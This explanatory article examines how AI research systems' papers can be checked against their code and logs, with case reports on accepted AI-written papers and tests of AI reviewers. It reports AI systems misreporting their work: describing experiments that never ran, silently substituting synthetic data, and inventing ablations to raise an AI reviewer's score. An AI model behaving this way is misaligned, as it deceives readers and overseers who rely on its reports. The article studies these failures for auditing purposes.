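# Reproducing results versus reviewing write-ups of AI-generated scientific research

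## What an AI research system leaves behind and how it can be checked

An AI research system, or AI scientist, is software built on large language models that plans experiments, runs them and writes up the results as a scientific paper. Most of these systems work in machine learning, where experiments are computer programs and need no laboratory. Reviewers have accepted a few of the resulting papers.

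A reader can check whether such a paper is sound in two ways. One is to read it, which is what conference and journal reviewers mostly do. The other is to examine the artifacts, meaning whatever the research process leaves besides the paper (code, data, logs and result files), to find out whether the experiments ran as described and produced the numbers in the tables. The two approaches can lead to opposite verdicts on the same paper, because a language model can write a competent results section about an experiment that never ran properly, and the prose may show no sign of the problem.

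### From idea to paper

*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) divides the work of most AI research systems into four stages: generating a hypothesis, running experiments, writing the paper and reviewing it. Between the experiments and the writing, the system also has to choose which results to report. The AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI developed with university researchers, is a good system for examining the files this work leaves behind, because *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes it in detail.

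The system first builds an archive of ideas, each with a title, a rationale and an experimental plan. It drops ideas that are too similar to papers it finds in Semantic Scholar, a literature database. The plan is the most useful part to an auditor because the system wrote it before any results existed.

In the version that works without a human-written code template, the experiments form a tree in which each node is one attempt. A language model writes a short plan and a Python script, which the system runs at once. If the script crashes, the node keeps the error message and a "buggy" label. If it finishes, it saves its measurements to structured files, a second script plots them, and a model that can read images criticises the plots. The system also takes notes after each experiment, like a laboratory journal. These notes are weaker evidence than the measurement files because a language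 model wrote them afterwards, whereas a program recorded the measurements as it ran. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which draws lessons from four attempts at autonomous research, therefore advises evaluators to work from raw logs and original outputs rather than from summary files.

A language model then compares the finished attempts and picks one as the starting point for the next round. The rounds run from a working prototype through tuning and the main experiments to ablations, which test how much each component contributes. Some nodes only repeat an earlier experiment with a different random seed (the number that fixes a program's random choices), and others combine the repeats into a mean and a standard deviation. The process leaves behind the whole tree, including discarded branches, but the paper need show only one path through it. Luo and colleagues examined The AI Scientist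 v2 and another system, Agent Laboratory, and found that the component that picks the winner in each system had access to results on the test set, the data that researchers hold back for one final measurement. This creates a risk of post-hoc selection, which means trying many variants, choosing one by its test result, and reporting it as if it had been the only one.

Finally, a language model fills in a conference paper template from the notes and plots to produce a PDF. The AI Scientist's own automated reviewer merges five model-written reviews into one verdict. It works from the PDF and doesn't use the detailed record in the tree.

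Errors can occur at each handover. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim*, name three links that have to hold: from a source to the idea it supports, from the idea to the code, and from the experiment to the claim. Among three runs of The AI Scientist v2 that they used as diagnostic cases, they found one in which the system proposed an add-on to an existing model but built a replacement for it. Such a run can produce a genuine score without testing the idea described in the paper.

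Outsiders never see much of this material. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 runnable research systems and found that 83% release code but only 38% release the seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run. They worked from public materials and did not test whether the released code still runs, so the share with usable code may be lower.

### Why reviewers seldom run code

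Peer review exists to help program chairs select papers that are sound and could make a significant impact on their field (Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet, 2026, *Position*). The chairs rely on reviewers for an expert reading of each paper. The *Main Track Handbook* (2026) of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, directs reviewers to focus on scientific content and clarity. It encourages authors to upload code but does not require it, and reviewers need not read any supplementary material.

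Few reviewers seem to check the code submitted with a paper. Hicsonmez and colleagues looked back over 74 submissions they had overseen at recent computer vision conferences. Sixteen came with some code, but only two of the 48 reviews of those submissions mentioned it, and only to thank the authors for the effort. This is one small group's experience in one field, but it fits reviewers' incentives, since reading someone else's research code takes far longer than reading nine pages of text and a reviewer usually has several papers to get through.

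Limited time and money also make it hard to reproduce results during review. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (2026) points out that conference timelines are too short for reviewers to replicate experiments, so venues implicitly trust the results that authors report. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) adds that running all the submitted code may exceed what a venue can afford. This trust has some basis with human authors, since somebody usually watched the experiments run, but an AI research system can go from an idea to a finished paper without anyone watching.

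### Five checks, from shallow to deep

Manuscript-only review requires the PDF and a reader who knows the field. The reader can establish whether the question is worth asking, whether the design would answer it if carried out as described, whether the baselines are fair, and whether the conclusions follow from the tables. Sometimes arithmetic alone can show that a reported number is impossible. If a paper gives a mean accuracy over five runs on a 50-question test, that mean has to be a multiple of 0.4%, so it can't be 84.1%. But the reader can't detect a false description of the work from the manuscript alone if the description is coherent.

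The easiest check beyond reading the paper is to compare its numbers with the logs and result files. Hicsonmez and colleagues propose that authors submit logs with every main experiment, showing dataset size, hardware use, training settings, learning curves and final scores. A match links the reported number to a recorded run. It does not show whether test data leaked into training, or whether the program looked up the answers by their identifiers instead of predicting them. Logs can also be faked, and Hicsonmez and colleagues concede that AI makes this easy.

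Code inspection means reading the program, without running it, to check whether it does what the paper describes. It requires the full code and a patient reader. Inspection is essential for detecting a wrong procedure because generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm, as *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) observes. But inspection alone cannot show that the code produced the published number. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* notes that a submission may contain a different implementation of a baseline from the one used for the paper.

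A rerun means executing the authors' code again and comparing the output with the paper. It requires the code, the data, the right software versions, enough computing power and preferably the original seeds. A successful rerun by outsiders meets the definition of reproducibility used by the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional body in computer science, which is that an independent team can obtain the result using the authors' code and data. Small differences in the output are normal because training involves chance.

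A lighter check is to rerun only the evaluation script on saved model outputs. When Hicsonmez and colleagues timed five experienced reviewers doing this, a short script took about 5 minutes and a longer one took between 45 minutes and an hour. Even a successful full rerun gives little evidence of whether the result is worth having. *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* cites an analysis of 18 algorithms from top conferences in which only 7 could be reproduced, and simple heuristics could beat 6 of those 7.

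Independent replication tests the same claim with newly written code or new data. It takes the most work of the five, and it is the only one that directly tests whether the claim holds outside the authors' own program. But a failed replication is hard to interpret. The researcher Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without consulting the authors' code, and counted a success when at least 75% of a paper's claims held up. Hicsonmez and colleagues report that he succeeded with 63.5% of the papers, and with 85% when the original authors helped. Some of the failures therefore probably came from missing details in the text rather than false results.

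### One number, five defects

In this hypothetical example, a paper reports that a question-answering model reached a mean accuracy of 84.1% over five seeds on a named public dataset with 1,000 test questions. The claim is false, and here are five separate ways that could have happened.

- The figure is the best seed. The five runs scored 84.1, 82.6, 82.2, 81.9 and 80.7%, which makes a mean of 82.3%. The code is fine, but the writing stage took the top value from the results file and called it the mean.
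- Synthetic data replaced the named dataset. A download failed early on, so the system wrote a function that generates artificial questions, and every run since has used it. The model really does score 84.1% on those.
- The value is hard-coded. Training kept crashing, and the system added a line that sets the accuracy to 0.841 and writes it to the results file.
- The metric has a bug. In each run the model leaves 60 questions unanswered, and the script leaves them out of the total. On average the model gets 791 of the remaining 940 right, or 84.1%. Out of the full thousand it is 79.1%.
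- The result came from an older version of the code. The early version scored 84.1%. The system then changed the model, and the version it released scores 82.9%.

| Defect | Paper alone | Logs and result files | Code inspection | Rerun | Independent replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seed | No | Yes | No | Yes | Perhaps; the gap is small |
| Synthetic data | No | If the log names the data | Yes | No | Probably, without the cause |
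| Hard-coded value | No | If the missing training record stands out | Yes | No, 84.1% again | Probably, without the cause |
| Metric bug | No | No | Yes, if the reader spots it | No, 84.1% again | Probably, if the metric is new code too |
| Older code | No | If the log records the version | No | Yes | Perhaps; the gap is small |

A rerun follows the same instructions again, so it reproduces both results. The program with the hard-coded value writes 0.841 again. The script with the buggy metric, given the same seeds and answers, drops the same 60 questions and arrives at 84.1% again. Someone who learned only that the rerun matched would count both results as confirmed.

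Deeper checks take more resources and are more ambitious, but they do not include the shallower ones. In this example, a reader could find all five defects from the logs and code without running anything, provided that the logs record every seed and the code version, and that the reader notices the bug. A rerun alone would reveal only two. It helps most when the logs are thin, because it can reveal the use of older code even if nobody recorded versions.

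### Error, misattribution, fabrication and deceit

The five defects also fall into three kinds. The metric bug is an error, in which the experiment ran but the program computed its result wrongly. The best seed, the synthetic data and the older code all yield misattributed numbers, which exist in the files but belong to something other than what the paper names. The hard-coded value is a fabrication because no experiment produced it. If the system had typed in 0.841 from a genuine earlier run, the number would instead be misattributed, and only the older logs could show the difference.

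Wang and colleagues separate confirmed mismatches from claims that nobody can verify because records are missing, and the second group can be much larger. In one of their research tasks, they examined 22 claims by The AI Scientist v2 that a described method was the one actually tested. They confirmed one mismatch. For 16 other claims, the records were insufficient to decide, so those claims should not be counted as either false or sound.

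None of these categories implies an intention to deceive. US rules on publicly funded health research likewise separate the act from the intent when judging people. The Code of Federal Regulations (2020) defines fabrication as "making up data or results and recording or reporting them", and excludes honest error from misconduct. Under the current online edition (eCFR), a finding of misconduct requires that the person acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. Guidance from the US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees these cases, warns that an action that looks like misconduct may be honest error (ORI, 2025). State of mind is often one of the most challenging issues for investigators (ORI, 2026), even though they can question the person.

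The files an AI research system leaves behind are usually the only evidence of whether it misreported its work deliberately, and they rarely settle the question. In one Agent Laboratory run, Luo and colleagues found that the system had created a synthetic dataset although the researchers had supplied a real one. The reason recorded in the logs was faster training or prototyping, and the paper did not disclose the switch. The system may have taken a shortcut that was never passed on to the writing stage, or it may have deliberately concealed the switch. The logged reason does not settle which, because a language model generated it too. The files do show that the paper misdescribed its data, which is enough to reject the reported number even if the cause is unknown.

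## Case reports of accepted papers and what inspection found

In 2025, peer reviewers accepted papers from three AI research systems: The AI Scientist-v2, Carl and Zochi. The AI Scientist-v2's developers inspected the code behind its accepted paper and published their findings, so readers can compare what the reviewers believed with what the code did.

### The AI Scientist-v2 at an ICLR workshop

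*The AI Scientist-v2* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2025) describes three papers that the system's developers submitted to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. The workshop, "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", collects negative results and received 43 submissions. Its organisers had agreed to the experiment and told reviewers that some submissions might come from an AI system, but not which ones.

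One paper scored 6, 7 and 6 out of 10, which put it in roughly the top 45%. The organisers would very probably have accepted it, but the team withdrew it, as agreed beforehand, because the field had no settled rules for publishing such work. The other two papers fell short, with scores of 3, 7 and 4 for one on detecting crop pests and 3, 3 and 3 for one on mislabelled training data, according to Sakana AI's *AI Scientist ICLR2025 Workshop Experiment*.

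No human edited the code, results or text, but people picked three ideas from about forty, ran the whole system several times on each, and submitted the best manuscript for each idea. For the pest paper they also downloaded the dataset by hand and cut it to a tenth of its size. Yamada and colleagues add in their 2026 article that they selected papers partly on whether the code correctly implemented the idea and ran without errors. The accepted paper therefore had serious defects even after passing a check that ordinary submissions don't get.

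### What the accepted paper's code did

The paper tests a way to help a neural network handle new combinations of familiar parts. The network, an LSTM, reads short arithmetic expressions such as "3+4" and predicts the answer. An LSTM is an older design that updates an internal summary, called the hidden state, after each symbol. The paper adds a penalty for large changes in the hidden state from one symbol to the next, and reports that the penalty did not help and sometimes made performance worse.

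The code applies the penalty to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each symbol before the LSTM processes it, rather than to the LSTM's hidden state. Yamada and colleagues treat this mainly as unclear wording, since embeddings are technically a hidden layer too. That seems generous, because the reviewers were assessing a method that the program never ran. The one who gave the paper a 7 liked the idea of "squeezing" the hidden state, and all three wanted a better explanation of why penalising changes in it should help.

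The second problem is that the code doesn't keep training expressions out of the test set, which the paper describes as 200 expressions "not seen during training". The code builds every expression in both sets by drawing two digits from 1 to 9 and an operator at random. When the team generated the data ten times with two operators, about 57% of the test set also appeared in the training set.

The true overlap was probably much higher. Two operators allow only 162 different expressions, and a training set of 1,000 random draws has about a 99.8% chance of containing any given one, so nearly every test question should be a repeat. The 57% figure may come from counting each distinct expression once, since 200 test draws contain about 115 distinct expressions, and 115 is 57% of 200. Either way, much of the test measured memory of expressions seen in training, even though the paper's conclusion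 is about new ones.

A third defect was visible in the PDF. According to an appendix, adding attention, a mechanism that lets the network weigh different parts of its input, made little difference to accuracy. The figure beside that claim shows 100% accuracy with attention and about 85% without it. Neither of the two reviews that the team had permission to publish mentions the contradiction. The developers reran the code and got the same results. When they then replaced the digits 1 to 9 with the numbers 10 to 19, accuracy fell to 56% with attention and to zero without it. The original results were real, but the task was too easy to be a good test of the network.

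The paper also has smaller mismatches with its code. It lists a dropout rate (a training setting) of 0.2 where the code used 0.3, and it names an activation function that the code doesn't contain. The team still called the paper technically sound and rated it 5 out of 10 for the workshop, a borderline accept, but judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference.

### The two rejected papers

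The paper on mislabelled data contains a clear fabrication. It examines calibration, or how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, and reports that a standard correction called temperature scaling improved calibration slightly. Yamada and colleagues found that the code defines temperature scaling but never uses it. They suspect that the writing stage, which had access to the plans and the code, did not detect that the experiment was never run. One reviewer complained that the effect of temperature scaling was unclear, but could not have learned from the manuscript alone that there had been no experiment.

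The pest paper claims to study "multi-dataset training", which normally means training one model on several datasets together. The system wrote a program to do this but could not get it to work, so it used a simpler one that trained a separate model on each dataset. The paper kept the original description. It also gives the size of the pest dataset as 25,126 images, although the developers had cut it to about 2,500. One reviewer asked what multi-dataset training could mean when the datasets had different numbers of classes, and another gave the paper a score of 7.

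### What the Nature article adds

*Nature* published *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* in March 2026, with Chris Lu as first author. The article reports that the workshop that accepted the AI-generated paper took 70% of submissions, compared with 32% for the ICLR main conference. It also lists common failures of The AI Scientist, including wrong implementations of the main idea, errors in running experiments, inaccurate citations and duplicated figures.

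The article also measures how well the system's own AI reviewer predicts conference decisions. On papers from 2025, which the underlying model could not have seen in training, its balanced accuracy was 66%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Human reviewers also scored 66% in an earlier consistency experiment at NeurIPS, but the AI reviewer accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected, compared with 17% for human reviewers.

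Even perfect agreement with conference decisions would not show that the AI reviewer can recognise a false paper, because the people who made those decisions mostly judged manuscripts too. The AI reviewer also supplied the scores behind one of the article's main results, a steady rise in paper quality with newer language models. The papers probably did get better in some respects, but the trend would look much the same if they had only become more convincing.

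### Carl and Zochi

The startup Autoscience Institute built an AI system called Carl and submitted four of Carl's papers to workshops at ICLR 2025. Reviewers accepted three of them without knowing that an AI system was involved, according to Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* (2026). AI News (2025) reports that the accepted papers were in the Tiny Papers track. Neither outlet gives the scores.

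Autoscience's staff told Carl at certain stages whether to continue or stop, corrected its citations and formatting, and copied in outputs from models that Carl could not call directly. They also helped with the related-work section and the language of the first paper. The company later withdrew the papers from the workshops to give organisers time to work out rules for such submissions. In April, Buntz (2025) reported in *R&D World* that an ICLR workshop had accepted a full-length paper by an improved version of Carl. Autoscience said this paper had needed only minor human edits to citations and formatting.

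Carl's papers may have had unusually thorough checks. According to Autoscience's account in AI News, its staff reviewed every line of the code and reran the experiments before submission, and outside researchers verified the work at a hackathon. The account omits what these checks found and how many papers failed them. The company also has a commercial interest in the results, since it had raised $14 million from investors by March 2026, as Buntz (2026) reports in *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. Its founder, Eliot Cowan, told Buntz that the company sometimes produces more papers than its staff can read, so the line-by-line review presumably covers only the papers it submits.

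Zochi, from the company Intology, reached the most selective venue of the three, the 2025 main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). An earlier Zochi paper, on adapting language models to new tasks, had scored 7, 6 and 7 at an ICLR 2025 workshop. In the forum post *AI-authored papers*, river describes that earlier paper as entirely the work of an AI system and finished within a week. However, *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report* (Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues, 2025) counts Intology's among the recent AI-generated papers that people edited by hand to some degree. This matters because correcting a false sentence also removes the evidence that the system wrote it.

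Miyai and colleagues ran two public Zochi papers through DeepReviewer, a language model trained to review papers, which rated them 4 and 5 out of 10. Those scores are well below the human reviewers' scores, but the comparison can't show whether the experiments ran as described, because DeepReviewer, like the human reviewers, reads only the manuscript.

### An independent test of the first AI Scientist

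The most detailed outside evaluation from this period is *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, 2025). It covers an older system, the first version of The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in 2024. A third-year computer science student set up the system and ran the experiments, with GPT-4o as the language model.

Before that version could start, the user had to supply a working experiment, a plotting script and seed ideas, all in a fixed format. The evaluators gave it a simple film-recommendation algorithm trained on MovieLens-100k, a small public dataset, and asked for ways to reduce the algorithm's energy use. They supplied two seed ideas and the system added ten. It labelled all twelve as novel, including micro-batching, a well-known technique.

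A coding assistant had up to five attempts to modify the experiment for each idea. The experiments for five of the twelve ideas never ran because of coding errors, and the assistant often cycled through the same flawed versions of the code. These failures were less worrying because a crash is obvious and none of the five ideas led to a manuscript.

The other seven experiments ran, but that did not make them valid. In one, the system was supposed to test an energy-saving variant of cross-validation, a way of estimating a model's accuracy by splitting the data several times and averaging the results. The variant was meant to adjust the number of splits between two and five, but the system's code used two every time and never reran the standard method for comparison. The variant then appeared to beat the standard method, although by design it can only save energy.

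Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven manuscripts, among both the performance figures and the experimental settings. How many were fabricated, rather than misattributed or miscopied, can't be determined from their count. A reader could see without any files that one manuscript had little basis for calling its algorithm energy-efficient, since training time had fallen only from 116 seconds to 115 and memory use had risen. Four manuscripts had missing or misplaced figures, repeated material or unfinished sections, and one still contained the placeholder "Conclusions Here".

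The system's built-in reviewer recommended rejecting all seven. Its reasons included weak theory and the use of a single small dataset, which the evaluators had chosen. It did not catch the flawed experiments or even the missing sections. The evaluators then gave it ten human-written papers, of which conferences had accepted five. It rejected nine, including all five accepted papers, and recommended accepting one that a conference had rejected. Because the reviewer rejected nearly everything it was given, the seven rejections are weak evidence that it had recognised the problems.

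This small test covered one dataset, one template and one research area, and later systems work differently. The AI Scientist-v2 needs no template and uses the tree search described earlier, which lets it debug failed attempts. Jr. AI Scientist, which researchers at the University of Tokyo built on v2, uses Claude Code for programming, a commercial coding agent that can manage projects with many files. It also converts ablation results into tables automatically, which Miyai and colleagues say greatly reduced copying errors. The 2024 system's failure rates are therefore not a reliable guide to those of current systems. However, these changes mostly address crashes and miscopied numbers, and do less to prevent a system from describing an experiment it never ran, as v2 did with temperature scaling.

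### How Jr. AI Scientist came to describe experiments that never ran

Jr. AI Scientist starts from a published paper and its code and tries to improve on the method. Miyai and colleagues ran it on three papers, with the original authors' permission. The system wrote six new papers from each, and the team picked the best one from each set. The team then compared the three chosen manuscripts with the code and the experimental results.

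Inspection found no citations to non-existent works and no methods that leaked test data. But two of the three papers described additional experiments that were never run, even though the writing agent had explicit instructions not to invent any. The third described a processing step that existed in the code as an option but was never switched on. The invented experiments tended to be in the ablations and supporting analyses, which readers check less closely than the main results.

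During development, the team had seen how such inventions can arise. The system sends its drafts to an AI reviewer and revises them based on its comments. When the reviewer wrote that the ablation studies were insufficient, the writing agent often added ablations that nobody had run, and the review score went up. The experiments were over by then, so the easiest way for the agent to satisfy the request was to change the text.

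To reduce fabrication, the team directly instructed the agent not to invent data or results and gave it a structured summary of every experiment, with its settings and outcomes. The summary was particularly important because without enough correct information, the agent still tended to fabricate even when explicitly told not to. Together, the two measures reduced fabrication but did not end it, as the chosen papers show.

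The AI reviewer could not catch any of this because it received only the manuscript. Miyai and colleagues point out that a paper could contain nothing but fabricated ablations and the reviewer would have no way to know. A more capable model might notice numbers that look too smooth or contradict each other, but it would need the result files to detect fabricated results that are consistent with each other.

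Higher scores did not mean more truthful papers either. For one of the three source papers, the team chose a manuscript that DeepReviewer had rated 6 out of 10. The team found more invented numbers and claims in others that had scored 6.25 and 6.50. The score differences are small and there were only six papers, so this doesn't establish a general pattern. But it suggests that letting a system revise or select its papers by AI review score is risky, because a fabricated ablation can raise the score.

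The team also found a coding error that neither a comparison with the logs nor a rerun would have revealed, because both would match the score in the paper. The task was to recognise images that belong to none of the categories a model knows. The standard evaluation program processes familiar images in some batches and unfamiliar images in others. Jr. AI Scientist often improved its results by adjusting each score according to the other scores in the batch. Because every batch held only one kind of image, the adjustment used information about the grouping that would not be available in real use. Miyai and colleagues say that a human expert can see the mistake immediately, but the expert would have to read the code.

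### The limits of case reports

The developers chose nearly all of these papers. Yamada and colleagues say they wanted to know whether their system could produce at least one paper that passes review, and they leave the question of how often it does so for later. The three papers from Jr. AI Scientist were chosen as the best of eighteen. Choosing the best manuscripts raises the acceptance rate and probably lowers the number of defects, because the teams looked at the code when making their selections. The seven manuscripts that Beel and colleagues evaluated are the exception because they were the system's entire output, but they come from the oldest system.

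Acceptance rates are hard to compare across venues. According to Buntz, Autoscience contrasts its three acceptances out of four with Sakana AI's one out of three, and notes that Sakana AI chose a niche workshop for negative results. The point about the workshop is fair, but Carl's first papers were in a track for very short papers, and with only three or four submissions each, the difference could easily be due to chance. Zochi's main-conference acceptance was harder to get, although a stricter venue does not necessarily mean that anyone examined the code.

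Sakana AI released the code and data from its workshop experiment, which is why outsiders can question the 57% figure. For Carl, the public evidence that the experiments were sound is largely its developer's own statement.

The inspection also had no human comparison group. It covered only the three AI-written workshop papers, and some of the other 40 submissions may have had test questions in their training data too.

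## Tests with planted errors show what a reader can detect

Reviewers who accept a flawed paper may have missed the flaw, or may have seen it and decided that it didn't matter. Acceptance also depends on the venue's standards and the competing submissions. A planted-error test measures detection alone. Researchers insert a known mistake into a real paper, give reviewers the text, and count how often the reviews point the mistake out. The result is the reviewer's recall, the share of known errors that the reviewer finds.

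A reviewer who objects to every sentence will have perfect recall, so a full test also needs to measure precision, the share of objections that are right. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluates an AI system for finding mistakes in machine learning papers. The research team measured recall on 90 mistakes it had planted in copies of five papers that its members had helped write. It measured precision by checking by hand all 316 possible mistakes that the system had flagged in 60 published papers.

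Other studies measure which reviews people or language models prefer. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, conclude that AI reviews now beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. In *Is AI review better than human review?* (2026), the biologist Heng Li objects that they used ChatGPT as a judge although language models tend to think alike, and that the former editors who also judged had not read the papers closely. A test with planted errors has an answer key, so the judge only has to decide whether a comment matches a known mistake.

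### 357 errors in thirty papers

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine learning preprints, all too recent for the tested models to have seen in training. They used four copies of each paper, one clean and three altered. An altered copy had one error in a citation, one in a number, one in the mathematics and one "general" error, such as a conflict between the methods and the results. The errors ranged from subtle, such as a second decimal that differed between the abstract and the body, to blatant, such as percentages that added up to more than 100.

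Twelve AI reviewers read the papers, and a panel of three language models from different companies decided which errors each reviewer had found. When prompted with a single sentence asking for a referee report, GPT-5.5 found 60.5% of the astrophysics errors, Claude Opus 4.7 found 36.7% and Gemini 3.1 Pro found 11.9%. The gap between the best and worst was about 50 percentage points in both fields, so a report that an AI reviewer found no errors means very little unless one knows which model was used.

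Six of the twelve had these detection rates, in per cent, with astrophysics before the slash and machine learning after it:

| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one-sentence prompt | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 12 / 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one-sentence prompt | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 37 / 44 |
| GPT-5.5, one-sentence prompt | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 61 / 64 |
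| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61 / 81 |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61 / 73 |
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 71 / 77 |

Skepthical, the team's own reviewer, has separate modules that recompute numbers, check algebra and read the cited papers. The detailed prompt gives a single model much the same instructions in 978 lines.

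Those instructions made a large difference to Claude Code, a coding agent that could run programs and download papers under either prompt. It found 29% of the astrophysics errors with the one-sentence prompt and 61% with the detailed one. Given the one-sentence prompt, it read the PDF and replied, but given the detailed prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts to check the papers' claims. The model and its tools were the same, so the extra detections came from being told to check.

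Citation errors were the hardest kind in both fields for nearly every system. A reader usually has to open the source to find out that a paper misquotes it. Claude Code never opened a source in the astrophysics runs, even with the detailed prompt. Skepthical is required to open them, and it found 47% of the astrophysics citation errors, compared with 27% for Claude Code. Skepthical lost this advantage in machine learning, probably because the models could already recall more of that literature and because more of the planted errors there could be caught with general knowledge.

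Human reviewers skip this step too. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported about 100 invented references in roughly 50 papers that NeurIPS had accepted for its 2025 conference. An invented reference with a plausible title and authors looks like any other entry in the list, but a search for the title would expose it. Such a reference shows that nobody looked it up, but it doesn't show that the paper's experiments are false.

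Zubeldia and colleagues also tested OpenReviewer-8B, a small model trained on about 79,000 reviews from two leading machine learning conferences. It found three of the 180 errors in the machine learning papers. Its size may explain much of that, but the result is a reason not to judge an AI reviewer by how closely its output resembles a human review.

On the clean copies, most systems were wrong in fewer than 10% of their objections. Mathematical objections were much less reliable. The adjudicators judged 30% of those from the stronger systems false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, so an author or editor should check such an objection before acting on it.

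The exact figures are uncertain because language models did almost all the adjudication, which a human checked for only one paper, and because the sample was small, at fifteen papers per field. Skepthical's lead is also fragile, since GPT-5.5 with a shorter version of the detailed prompt scored within two points of it in both fields.

### Missing information

Most of those errors added something wrong to the text. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, also tested omissions. After the models found nearly all of a first set of errors, he planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. To make this test harder, he removed sentences whose absence a careful reader should notice, such as the explanation of how a study calculated its main outcome.

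The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the worst, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. Together, the systems found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions. In one, Litvak removed a paper's statements about preregistration (a public plan filed before the data come in) and about whether the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked.

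This is directly relevant to AI research systems, because a paper that conceals post-hoc selection will omit the other attempts. A reviewer can still ask how many variants the authors tried, but has to know what a complete paper would contain to think of the question, since nothing in the text prompts it.

The gain from pooling suggests that different models miss different things, but AI reviewers still raise the same points more often than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, found that the points raised by two AI reviewers overlapped by 21.0% on average, compared with 3.1% for two human reviewers.

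Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 found 71 errors by making 512 comments on the ten papers, and nobody knows how many of the other comments were right. Systems that commented more tended to find more errors, so part of the difference between them may come from how many comments they made.

### Harsh and blind at once

It is easy to mistake a severe reviewer for a careful one. *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026) tested this with 200 articles published in 2026 by 20 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. Four language models reviewed each article, and 605 of the 800 reviews (75.6%) recommended major revision or rejection. The rate for individual models ranged from 17.5% to 100%. The models then reviewed the same articles with one methodological or statistical flaw planted in each, and found between 17.0% and 60.5% of the flaws.

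A model can give a flawed paper a damning review without finding the flaw. Almost any paper could have had a larger sample, more comparisons or a longer discussion of its limits, and a model that has learned what referee reports look like can make these complaints about sound and flawed papers alike. The reviewer built into the first AI Scientist rejected nearly everything it was given, and may have worked in much the same way.

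A harsh verdict is informative only if flawed papers receive it more often than sound ones. Suppose half the papers are flawed, and a reviewer gives a harsh verdict to 75.6% of the sound ones. Even if the reviewer also gave a harsh verdict to every flawed paper, that verdict would raise the chance that a paper is flawed only from 50% to 57%. A harsh verdict from the model that was harsh on all 200 articles carries no information.

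Some of the harshness may have been deserved, because published articles contain real errors and editors at these journals often ask for major revisions before they accept a paper. But this can't explain why the share of articles that drew a demand for more work was 17.5% with one model and 100% with another.

*Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) found AI reviewers that missed errors, gave inflated scores and described figures they had not received. *BadScientist* (2025) reports that AI reviewers have also given accepting scores to papers with invented results, sometimes while raising concerns about the papers' integrity. The score that rose when Jr. AI Scientist added invented ablations likewise did not reflect whether the paper was true. The specific objections in an AI review are therefore more useful than its overall recommendation, since a person can check them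 against the paper.

### Human reviewers on the same test

The evidence suggests that people often do worse than AI reviewers, so these results don't count against AI reviewers in particular. *ReviewerGPT?* (Liu and Shah, 2023) cites four controlled experiments from 1998 to 2008 in which flawed papers frequently got past human reviewers.

*Keep calm and carry on* describes a test in which researchers added nine major and five minor errors to each of three medical papers and sent them to more than 600 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. *Variability among large language models in assessing CONSORT compliance* reports that nearly a quarter of the reviewers in a test with nine such errors found one or none.

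Machine learning has less evidence of this kind. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) mentions an experiment at a major conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a planted flaw. The experiment used a single flaw, though, which may have been very hard to see.

Human reviewers also miss problems that nobody planted. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers* measured how accurately reviewers judged whether nine aspects of the reporting were adequate in each of 119 manuscripts about clinical trials. The usual peer review process got an average of 5.03 of the nine right, compared with 4.5 expected from random guessing. Junior researchers who had never reviewed a trial averaged 6.39 after a short training module and with an online checklist. Like Claude Code, people seem to find more problems when told what to look for.

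The most direct comparison between people and current models uses the three papers from the *BMJ* experiment. In 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California gave them to 15 language models. Geekweek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?* reports that the models found between 53% and 96% of the errors, while the 607 human reviewers found 27%. The best model was Claude Opus 5.5.

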